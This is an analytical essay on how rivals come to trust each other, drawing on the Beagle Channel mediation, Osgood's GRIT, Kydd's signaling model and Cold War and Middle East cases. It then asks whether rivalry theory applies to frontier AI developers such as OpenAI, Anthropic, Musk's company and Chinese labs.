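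Britain's defeat of Argentina in the Falklands in June 1982 discredited the generals, and Raúl Alfonsín won the 1983 election after promising to end the conflict with Chile. His government also wanted to cut military spending and reduce the armed forces' influence, which would be easier without that conflict. Six weeks after he took office, the two countries signed a declaration of peace and friendship, and in June 1984 both accepted the Vatican's final proposal. Argentine voters approved the treaty by a large majority in a nonbinding referendum, and the foreign ministers signed it in November.

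Key Argentine negotiators told Laudy that no agreement was possible before Alfonsín took office. They are probably right about a final treaty, but Argentina's position had started to change earlier. In July 1983, while the generals still ruled, a Chilean negotiator and an Argentine ambassador met in The Hague and wrote an unofficial outline of a deal. Argentina would give up the islands, and Chile would accept a narrow strip of sea around them and no share in Argentina's waters. Both governments allowed talks on that basis. The defeat in the Falklands may therefore have mattered before the change of regime did.

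Only Argentina changed its political system. Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since 1973, was still in power when Chile signed. This fits the finding in *Democracy and the settlement of international borders, 1919 to 2001* that two neighbors are rarely both democracies before they settle their border.

The mediation also helped shape the final terms. The arbitrators had been asked a legal question about who owned what, whereas the Vatican could treat the islands separately from the sea around them. Gaining the islands along with a wide zone of the Atlantic would have given Chile resources and a strategic position that it could later use against Argentina. Islands with only a narrow strip of sea gave it much less. Rider and Owsiak's theory is about land borders, but their reasoning suggests that such a deal should be easier to trust.

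Ripeness explains the beginning of the mediation better than its end. The near-war of December 1978 frightened both governments into talks, much as Zartman would expect. But Argentina signed the 1984 treaty after changing its mind about what it wanted, for reasons that had little to do with the stalemate with Chile. By then the two countries did most of the negotiating directly, so Alfonsín might have reached a settlement without the Vatican if they had still avoided war with each other until then. *A Bottle of Wisdom, a Barrel of Prudence* (Muzas 2023) notes that Chile and Argentina have remained at peace since. Yet a researcher who counted only settlements reached within five years would have recorded the mediation as a failure.

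## Unilateral concessions and how a rival comes to be believed

Argentina and Chile had the Vatican to carry their offers, but many rivals have to persuade each other directly. Saying that it wants peace does little to persuade a government's rival, because a government that only wanted its rival to lower its guard would say the same thing. To be believed, a sincere government has to do something that a deceptive one would probably not do.

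### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He proposed that the United States make a series of concessions to the Soviet Union without waiting for a treaty, and called the plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints his rules, and Russia Matters and the Belfer Center describe how he meant them to work:

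1. The government announces in advance that it will take conciliatory steps as a deliberate policy, and invites its rival to reciprocate.
2. Its first step is small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, but large enough for the rival to notice.
3. It continues for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing. The steps come from different areas, such as science, trade and law as well as weapons, and the rival can't predict the next one.
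4. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a somewhat larger step.
5. If the rival does something warlike, the government responds firmly enough to show that it isn't weak, but not so harshly that it rules out further progress.

A single concession can have many explanations, such as a tight budget or a trick. Osgood's rules make some of these less plausible. A government that announces a policy in advance is probably not just saving money, and a trick becomes a burden if the government has to keep it up for years. But the rules don't specify how large a step must be to convince anyone, and a deceitful government could take a completely safe step as easily as an honest one.

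### What a rival should learn from a concession

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy players can use concessions to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the argument in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his model, a trustworthy player would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, and an untrustworthy player has the opposite preference. The numbers below are one example.

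| Outcome | Value to a trustworthy player | Value to an untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| It exploits the other | 3 | 4 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| The other exploits it | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a trustworthy player thinks its rival is trustworthy with probability p, and expects a trustworthy rival to cooperate and an untrustworthy one not to. Cooperating is then worth 4p on average, and refusing is worth 3p + (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good if

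4p ≥ 3p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 0.5.

If each of two trustworthy players puts the probability at 0.3, neither will cooperate, although both would be better off if they did.

Now one of them makes a concession. How much the other should learn depends on how likely each type of rival was to make it. If 80 percent of trustworthy rivals and 20 percent of untrustworthy ones would have done so, the new estimate is

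(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63,

which is high enough for cooperation. But if 90 percent of trustworthy and 80 percent of untrustworthy rivals would have made the concession, the estimate rises only to 0.33. Most rivals of either type would have done the same, so the concession is little better than a promise. The same test applies to companies, including to the unilateral offer that Anthropic made in September 2026.

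Many weak signals could add up. If they were independent, it would take eight concessions of the 90-and-80 kind to get from 0.3 to above 0.5. But a government that faked the first would probably fake the next few as well, so repeating an easily faked gesture adds less than this suggests. The increasing size of Osgood's steps therefore matters more than their number.

A costly signal is an act that a hostile party would be less willing to perform than a well-meaning one. It has to be risky enough to deter most deceivers, but small enough that an honest government can survive if its rival takes advantage. Kydd's model has two rounds. The first-round payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, which can vary, and the second-round payoffs are the same as in the table. Each player initially believes with probability t that the other is trustworthy.

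An untrustworthy player who pretends to be trustworthy gives up α in the first round, whatever the other player does. If the other player is trustworthy, the pretender can exploit it in the second round and get 4 instead of 1. Pretending therefore doesn't pay if α is at least 3t. A trustworthy player also gains 3t on average from being believed. In the first round, cooperating gains it α if the other player is trustworthy and costs it α if not, an average cost of α(1 − 2t) when t is below 0.5. Cooperation in the first round separates the two types if

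3t ≤ α ≤ 3t / (1 − 2t).

Kydd's most optimistic result is that some first step of the right size exists however little the players trust each other, because the upper limit is always above the lower one. But with t = 0.1, the first step has to be between 30 and 37.5 percent as important as what comes later, while with t = 0.3 it can be anywhere from 90 to 225 percent. A very distrustful government therefore needs a smaller first step and has less room for error. Real governments don't know each other's payoffs or level of trust, so they could easily miss a range as narrow as 30 to 37.5 percent.

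### Kennedy's test moratorium, 1963

When President Kennedy announced on June 10, 1963, that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not, both sides knew that such a halt could be temporary, because an earlier one had broken down. In March 1958 the Soviet Union had said that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the moratorium took hold only after seven months and "many hurried tests", and it lasted until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

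The Soviets still responded quickly. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech. Within ten days the two governments had agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline". On August 5 they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

This is roughly the sequence Osgood had hoped for, but the moratorium can't have been very informative by itself. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could have started another at any time. A deceitful government might well have made the same announcement. The rest of the speech was probably a better signal, because Kennedy took a political risk by asking Americans to reexamine their own attitude toward the Soviet Union.

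The treaty had other causes too. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before the speech. In the speech, Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow. The treaty also followed years of negotiation over a complete ban (Burr and Montford, 2003). The speech may have sped up an agreement that both sides already wanted.

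It isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center says Kennedy knew the book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The case therefore supports the idea of a unilateral first step more than Osgood's whole plan.

The exchange of concessions had slowed by the autumn of 1963. Clinton St. Quarterly quotes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who thought that public hopes were rising too fast for Washington, that allies such as West Germany were objecting, and that the administration wanted no more accommodations before an election year. Soviet leaders had begun to make their own offers, which put pressure on the Americans to respond. A government that starts trading concessions may therefore stop because its rival cooperates too much. The de-escalation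 was real but limited. Nuclear testing continued underground, and an essay in The New York Review of Books regards the treaty as a success only in appearance.

### Sadat in Jerusalem, 1977

Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel is the best-known unilateral gesture between rivals, and it broke most of Osgood's rules. Schulze's *UNSC Resolution 338, 22 October 1973* recounts that Sadat told the Egyptian parliament on November 9, 1977, that he was willing to go to Israel to make peace. The Israeli government invited him, and he arrived ten days after the speech. Until then, Arab governments had refused to negotiate with Israel face to face. Sadat couldn't take the visit back, and he hadn't started with a smaller gesture.

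The visit was informative because a hostile Egyptian leader would have been very unlikely to make it. By going, Sadat treated Israel as a legitimate state, outraged Egypt's allies and lost members of his own government. The visit also addressed Israelis' doubts. The Jerusalem Post notes that Israeli governments had been asking for direct negotiations since the 1967 war.

Yet Sadat gave up almost nothing that Israel could have used in a war. Egypt's army stayed where it was, and in his speech to the Israeli parliament he still demanded complete withdrawal from the territories Israel occupied in 1967. Most of the risk was to his own position and to Egypt's standing among Arab states. This suggests that a leader can show a rival his intentions without making his country easier to attack, if he chooses a concession whose risks are political.

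Israel's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, was not convinced. Just before the visit, he warned in a newspaper interview that it might be cover for an attack. His fear had some basis, since Egypt had surprised Israel in the 1973 war. Sadat had some earlier dealings with Israel to guide him. An Egyptian envoy had met Israel's foreign minister secretly in Morocco that September, and the two armies had already carried out two limited agreements in the Sinai.

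The visit also did not settle the terms of peace. The Wilson Center's *An American Journalist Looks Back* describes both Sadat and Menachem Begin as unhappy halfway through the visit with how it was going. Begin visited Egypt in December but offered no concession of similar size. The treaty came in 1979, after "many months of U.S.-brokered negotiations" (The Washington Institute, *Sadat's Journey to Jerusalem*, 2007). The visit made serious bargaining possible, but the two sides still had to bargain because Israelis could believe that Sadat wanted peace and still refuse his terms.

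Other leaders may find Sadat's example hard to copy. *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem* uses declassified documents to explain his decision by prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks to avoid losses. Saunders sees the same tendency behind new rivalries. A leader who was not facing losses might have decided against the trip, even with the same odds of success.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts, 1960–61

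A rival can also pocket a concession, accepting the benefit and giving nothing back. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million men, about a third. The United States did not cut its own forces in return, and in the spring of 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more military spending. The CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961) records that on July 8 Khrushchev called for a halt to the reductions and announced a larger defense budget, citing the crisis over Berlin and Germany.

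Cutting the army by a third is a far larger step than promising to pause testing, but it was weak evidence of Soviet intentions. Khrushchev had explained that nuclear missiles made large armies less necessary, so an aggressive Soviet government might have made the same cut to save money. He had also been demanding since 1958 that Western troops leave West Berlin. American officials could reasonably conclude that he wanted to save money rather than improve relations.

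To the Soviets, the episode looked like proof that restraint went unrewarded. Khrushchev's reversal also gave American skeptics a reason to discount the next offer. Osgood would have advised Khrushchev to continue despite the lack of a response, but few governments could have done that during a crisis like the one over Berlin, even if they had helped to cause it.

### What experiments have found

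Psychologists tested parts of GRIT in the laboratory with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. In one experiment, 48 people played 30 rounds against a simulated partner who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After round ten, some subjects received a note saying, in effect, that the partner would cooperate if they did. Others received a note in Osgood's style, saying that the partner would cooperate because that was how both could earn the most. Both notes produced more cooperation than no note. The Osgood-style note produced more than the other, especially in the last ten rounds, when the partner was easiest to exploit.

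Another experiment with 96 people tested whether the approach still works when subjects see their partner's move before choosing, and so can exploit it without risk. The partner announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, but retaliated at times. Subjects still cooperated more than a control group whose partner cooperated half the time and announced nothing.

The size of the retaliation also seems to matter. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, had 60 women threaten a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty for not cooperating. When a subject imposed the penalty, the opponent took back 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, and later began making honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects who had lost ten points cooperated more in response to these promises than those who had lost five or twenty. This fits Osgood's rule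 about a measured response.

These experiments show that conciliation can work on strangers playing for points. They are much weaker evidence about rivals, because the simulated partner really was going to cooperate and the subjects had no history of being attacked by it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model more directly. They had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round game for money in randomly matched pairs. The computer gave each player payoffs that made them either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round's stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type.

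The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence that a partner was trustworthy. At the highest stakes, their share was nearly 85 percent, but few players risked making one. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between.

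Trustworthy pairs still failed to cooperate much more often than the model predicts. Averaged over all levels of trust, their best cooperation rate in the second round was just over 40 percent. With high initial trust, it was 54 percent. With low initial trust, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed even at intermediate stakes, so distrust was a much larger obstacle than Kydd's theory implies.

Many players were also too pessimistic for their own good. Among trustworthy players who would have gained by cooperating first, those who refused were slower to trust a partner who cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. I would not expect real rivals to do much better. Government officials might reason more carefully than the students who played, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge, but the students knew the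 exact odds and had no past wars to resent.

### When the rival explains a concession away

In Kydd's model both sides know what a hostile government would do, but real observers disagree about it. The concession that raised trust from 0.3 to 0.63 should raise it only to 0.33 for an official who thinks that 70 percent of hostile rivals would also make it, to gain time or because they are short of money. Someone who thinks every hostile rival would make it should become slightly more suspicious.

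When the Soviet Union announced a large troop cut in 1956, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, suggested that the discharged soldiers might do more harm making weapons than serving in the army. An official who can explain both an arms buildup and a troop cut as signs of hostility will learn nothing about the rival's intentions from either.

Survey experiments suggest that this habit is common. *Quick on the Draw* reports that a representative sample of Americans saw a foreign country mobilizing a small part of its army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see it withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studied American reactions to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and found that the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to be reassured. A concession may therefore divide a rival's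 public instead of winning over its hawks.

Rivals are sometimes right to doubt a concession. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that a rising state has good reason to behave well until it is stronger, so its concessions today are weak evidence of what it will do later. This is the commitment problem again. A state can also concede on an issue it cares little about. And honest governments may avoid signaling because the available signals would leave them vulnerable.

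One reply is that a government can choose a concession that skeptics have already said a hostile rival would never make, as Sadat did when he agreed to talk to Israel directly. The skeptics may still find a new explanation, but it will be harder to defend. A government also doesn't have to persuade everyone on the other side. Yoder and Haynes found that some players assumed the worst and others didn't, so an offer that fails with one leader might work with the next.

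A government can also signal its intentions through domestic policy. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarizes an argument by Roseanne McManus and her co-authors that domestic choices often build trust better than arms reductions, because they can reveal a government's intentions without giving an untrustworthy rival anything to exploit. Gorbachev's reforms are an example. But a government can be liberal at home and aggressive abroad, so a rival can infer its foreign intentions from its domestic policy only to the extent that the two are linked.

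### The missing failures

The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people write more about concessions that worked. Suppose one concession in ten succeeds, and historians write about 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures. Half of the cases they write about will then be successes. Sadat is much better known for his 1977 trip to Jerusalem than for expelling most of Egypt's Soviet military advisers in July 1972. Washington had wanted the advisers out but gave him almost nothing in return.

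Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher records every attempt, including those that fail. They support the claim that concessions of the right size can build trust, but we can't learn from them how often governments succeed. To find out, someone would have to list unilateral concessions between rivals as they were announced and follow them all, including those that nobody answered.

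## Whether AI developers are rivals in the same sense

Findings about rival states can apply to frontier developers only by analogy, and the argument for applying them has five premises:

1. The developers clash repeatedly.
2. They see each other as enemies, not just as competitors.
3. They expect further conflict.
4. They contest something that is hard to divide.
5. No authority above them enforces their deals.

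The argument is that if all these premises are true, whatever calms rivalries between states should also calm rivalries between developers. This doesn't strictly follow, because companies could differ from states in some other important way. But the analogy can still partly hold if one premise is false. The commitment problem, for example, depends heavily on the fifth premise and hardly at all on the second, since two parties with no ill will can still be unable to trust each other's promises. The premises also fit some pairs of developers much better than others.

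### OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) attributes the split to disagreements about safety, commercialization and the leadership style of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The two companies are therefore former partners, like many of the rival states that Saunders studied.

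Within two years, fear of Anthropic was affecting OpenAI's decisions. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and later said it had held Claude back to do safety research. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters feature based largely on unnamed sources, OpenAI heard rumors of the project in mid-November, and Altman told employees to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later.

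If these accounts are right, OpenAI rushed because it was afraid of a competitor that had been holding back, which resembles the security dilemma. But OpenAI had already been considering a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, so the rumors probably brought the launch forward by only three or four months.

Relations worsened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and talked briefly with Amodei about merging the two companies under Amodei's leadership. Altman returned within days, but Daily Sabah reports that many OpenAI employees stayed angry about the proposal. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but made an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

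Until 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mostly avoided attacking each other by name. In May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco that called its product "the one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to Altman's firing. It went further in February 2026 with Super Bowl advertisements that mocked the idea of advertising in chatbots, under headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Deception". The advertisements didn't name OpenAI, but OpenAI was planning to sell advertising in ChatGPT. Altman called them funny but "clearly dishonest", and wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, denied that the advertisements were about OpenAI.

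Later that month, at an AI summit in India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi encouraged the executives on stage to join hands. Altman and Dario Amodei, who were standing next to each other, refused.

The most serious clash involved the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. In a memo to Anthropic's employees that leaked within days, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees that Anthropic's reported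 revenue was inflated. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting practices.

Thompson's method identifies strategic rivals by how officials describe the other side, so the memos would count for a lot under it. Companies mock their competitors in advertisements to win customers, so the Super Bowl campaign is weak evidence of enmity. Amodei's memo is better evidence because he wrote it for his own staff, although anyone who writes to a whole company should expect a leak. The memo also shows what Amodei thought of Altman during a crisis, which may differ from how the rest of Anthropic sees OpenAI.

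### OpenAI and Elon Musk's company

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and invested $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposal to take control. In 2023 he started a competing developer, xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, which turned the offer down.

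Musk and his companies have fought OpenAI mainly in court. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its leaders, alleging that they had abandoned its mission of benefiting humanity in order to make money. OpenAI countersued in 2025, accusing him of trying to slow it down for his own benefit. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the allegations and that Musk announced he would appeal.

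xAI also sued OpenAI in 2025 for allegedly hiring its engineers in order to obtain trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed that case for the second time in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal, and hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

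A third lawsuit, by xAI and Musk's social media company X, accused Apple and OpenAI of violating antitrust law by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 on undisclosed terms but kept those against OpenAI (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). The court refused OpenAI's request to see the settlement because it found the terms irrelevant to the remaining case (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The judge had scheduled the trial for a four-week period starting on October 19, 2026 (MLex, *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements*, 2025).

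OpenAI and Musk's company are closer than OpenAI and Anthropic to the kind of rivalry that researchers identify by counting disputes, because there have been so many hostile acts between them in under three years. But a lawsuit is much more controlled than a militarized dispute, because a judge decides when it ends. Musk can only appeal a ruling, whereas Argentina could declare the Beagle Channel award void and prepare to invade.

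Musk's companies also dropped their claims against Apple "with prejudice", which means the courts won't let them bring the same claims again. States have nothing quite like this, because a government that gives up a claim to territory can revive it once it is stronger. But the parties to a lawsuit can still find something new to fight about.

### American and Chinese developers

The main dispute between American and Chinese developers is about distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. American developers generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

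In January 2025, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It repeated the accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000, less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek.

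These figures come from the accuser. They are better evidence that someone collected Claude's answers than that the answers contributed much to the Chinese models' abilities. That contribution would depend on how the developers used the answers in training. DeepSeek's researchers had told reviewers for the journal *Nature* in 2025 that they did not deliberately train R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model could have contained such outputs.

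American developers copy each other as well. In April 2026 OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk called it a general practice among AI companies and, when pressed, answered "Partly". If the practice is common, distillation by a Chinese company is weak evidence of special hostility. American developers may still fear it more from Chinese companies, because they have little hope of stopping them in court.

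It is less clear that the Chinese developers regard the American ones as enemies. DeepSeek, for example, lets anyone, including its American competitors, download its models. Much of the hostility comes from the two governments, whose rivalry resumed in 1996 by Echevarria's dating, and from American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Even if an American and a Chinese developer were on good terms, therefore, their governments might not let them cooperate.

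### How well the premises hold

| Premise | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Musk's company | American and Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated clashes | Yes, mostly in words | Yes, mostly in court | Yes, over copying and chips |
| See each other as enemies | Their leaders seem to | Their leaders do | Unclear on the Chinese side |
| Expect further conflict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stakes hard to divide | The technical lead | The technical lead and control of OpenAI | The technical lead and national power |
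| No authority to enforce deals | False for contracts, mostly true for safety policies | Same | Mostly true |

The fourth premise is false if the developers compete only for customers. Many businesses buy from more than one developer, and the market is growing quickly. SpaceX told investors that AI was a $26.5 trillion opportunity, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). That figure is a sales pitch, but even a much smaller market would leave room for several large companies.

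Developers can't share the technical lead in the same way. If the leading company can use its models to speed up its own research, a small lead could become a large one, and the second-place company may never catch up. The lead would then resemble the land with "power endowments" that Rider and Owsiak found hard to divide, because having it helps a company get more of it. How well the fourth premise holds depends mostly on how much a lead in AI helps a company extend it. James Fearon doubted that many issues between states are truly indivisible, since one side can compensate the other with something else. Companies can do this more easily than states because they can pay in cash or shares.

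Companies and states differ most on the fifth premise. OpenAI and Anthropic could write a safety agreement as a contract and ask an American court to enforce it, within the limits that antitrust law sets on deals between competitors. But most existing safety commitments are policies that companies write themselves and can change, rather than contracts. Musk sued OpenAI partly to hold it to its founding mission, but he filed too late, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken any promise.

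Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. In the new version, it promises to delay development of potentially catastrophic models as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios quotes it. The condition is understandable, since a company that stops while others continue may achieve little. But if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to delay at any time, and none would if the leaders were close together. Copying also helps followers catch up, which releases the leader from its promise sooner.

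No court has effective power over both an American and a Chinese developer. Each developer answers to its own government, and neither government answers to a higher authority. The analogy between developers and states is strongest in this case, partly because the two governments are involved.

### What companies can do that states can't

A rivalry between companies can end because one buys the other or fails, which rarely happens to states. OpenAI and Anthropic might have merged in November 2023, ending a three-year feud within weeks, if OpenAI's board had pursued the idea. The chance of a merger or failure also makes long-term promises between companies less valuable. If each of two companies had a 10 percent chance per year of merging or failing, the chance that both would still be independent in five years would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

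Employees also move between rivals. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in mid-2024 after writing that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who have worked at both companies know things about the other side that a government could learn only from spies, so developers should be less likely than states to misjudge each other. But these moves also cause disputes, including xAI's lawsuit and Apple's accusation in July 2026 that OpenAI had taken its trade secrets. In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

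Investors, suppliers and customers can restrain companies in ways that have no close equivalent among states. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor when the board fired Altman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated Altman's return. Google competes with Anthropic but also sells access to Anthropic's models. *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, raises the question of whether frontier developers will become independent competitors or stay dependent on the large technology companies. The more dependent they are, the more a few investors could do to impose a settlement if they wanted one.

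There are also more than two developers. Six companies form 15 pairs. If a safety agreement required every pair to stay on tolerable terms, and each pair independently had a 90 percent chance of doing so, the agreement would have only a 21 percent chance of surviving (0.9^15). Separate agreements between each company and a government or an auditor would avoid much of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to get along with one another.

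A focus on one feud can also exaggerate its importance. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic has led to a race toward more powerful models. The schism has probably made both companies move faster. But OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in Musk's case that the company had restructured to compete with Google DeepMind, so OpenAI would still have reasons to race if Altman and Amodei made peace.

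The time scale is different too. Anthropic is less than six years old, and ChatGPT came out four years ago. No pair that includes Anthropic could meet the 20-year requirement for an enduring rivalry before the 2040s. If Anthropic's conflict with OpenAI ended today, a researcher using the ten-year rule could not record the end until December 2036, by which time either company might have a different owner or no longer exist. It would be more useful to test whether developers keep a particular agreement through the next two or three model releases, or through the next public quarrel.

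### Research on rivalry between competitors

In psychology and management research, a rivalry need not involve a military threat. In *The Psychology of Rivalry* (2010), Gavin Kilduff, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Barry Staw asked student sportswriters how strongly college basketball teams felt about particular opponents. Rivalry was stronger between teams that were near each other, similar in status and evenly matched in past games. Much of the rivalry depended on the particular pair rather than on how competitive either team was in general.

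OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description well. Both are in San Francisco, they sell similar products, and they were becoming more evenly matched when the feud became public. OpenAI had about three times Anthropic's revenue at one point in 2025, but by early March 2026 its annualized revenue was $25 billion and Anthropic's was more than $19 billion, according to *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026). The narrowing gap may have contributed to the feud, but the planned advertising in ChatGPT and the Pentagon dispute also gave them new things to fight about in the same months.

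In *Whatever It Takes to Win* (2016), Kilduff and other colleagues found that rivalry makes people more willing to behave badly. Participants in their experiments were more likely to deceive a rival than another competitor, and Italian soccer matches between rival clubs had more unsportsmanlike conduct. If executives react in the same way, a feud could lead developers to take risks with safety that ordinary competition would not. But the effect on a company's decisions may be smaller because executives, unlike players and experimental subjects, answer to boards, lawyers and regulators.

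Joel Baum and Helaine Korn's *Dynamics of Dyadic Competitive Interaction* (1999) examined how often commuter airlines in California entered and left each other's markets. As two airlines came to compete in more markets, they at first entered each other's markets more often. Beyond a certain point they did so less, presumably because each could retaliate in many markets at once. OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly compete in the same markets, so they could eventually become more cautious with each other. But airlines that stay out of each other's markets may just be keeping fares high, and developers could likewise compete less on price without becoming any more careful about safety.

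### Which findings could carry over

The average length of an enduring rivalry and the share of rivalries that ended in peace do not give even a rough estimate for AI developers. Both figures reflect how governments and armies behaved over two centuries, while AI companies may merge, fail or change their main product within a few years.

Findings about leaders and mediators are harder to judge for companies, because the evidence comes from elections, coups and wars. A new chief executive could end a feud that is mostly personal, and an investor or a government could carry messages between rivals, but these are hypotheses.

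Explanations based on incentives are more likely to apply to AI developers, because they don't depend on whether the parties are states. The commitment problem can arise wherever nobody can penalize a party for breaking a promise. That is the case for many safety commitments between American developers and nearly all possible ones between American and Chinese developers.

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms was also a costly signal. The company lost a customer and received a damaging label, so a company that cared only about revenue would have been less likely to refuse. The signal was weaker than it first appears, because Claude went to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. Anthropic may not have expected this, but a skeptic at OpenAI could say that the refusal was good marketing. The refusal also signaled that Anthropic would accept losses to keep some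 limits on the use of its models, which is different from signaling that it would keep a deal with OpenAI.

Links between rivalries matter at least as much among developers as among states. Musk's SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to sell computing power to Anthropic, the same month Musk lost his case against OpenAI. One customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The deal gives SpaceX a financial interest in the success of one of its competitors. SpaceX made a similar deal with Google in June, so a wish to rent out its chips is enough to explain the Anthropic deal, without an alliance against OpenAI.

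If the commitment problem applies to AI developers, they should cooperate most readily where a broken promise would do little to change who leads. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behavior in models would be easier than agreeing to delay a new model, even between companies whose leaders dislike each other. If developers refused to share even low-risk safety information while a feud was at its worst, personal hostility would be the better explanation.

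## What brought hostile developers to cooperate on safety

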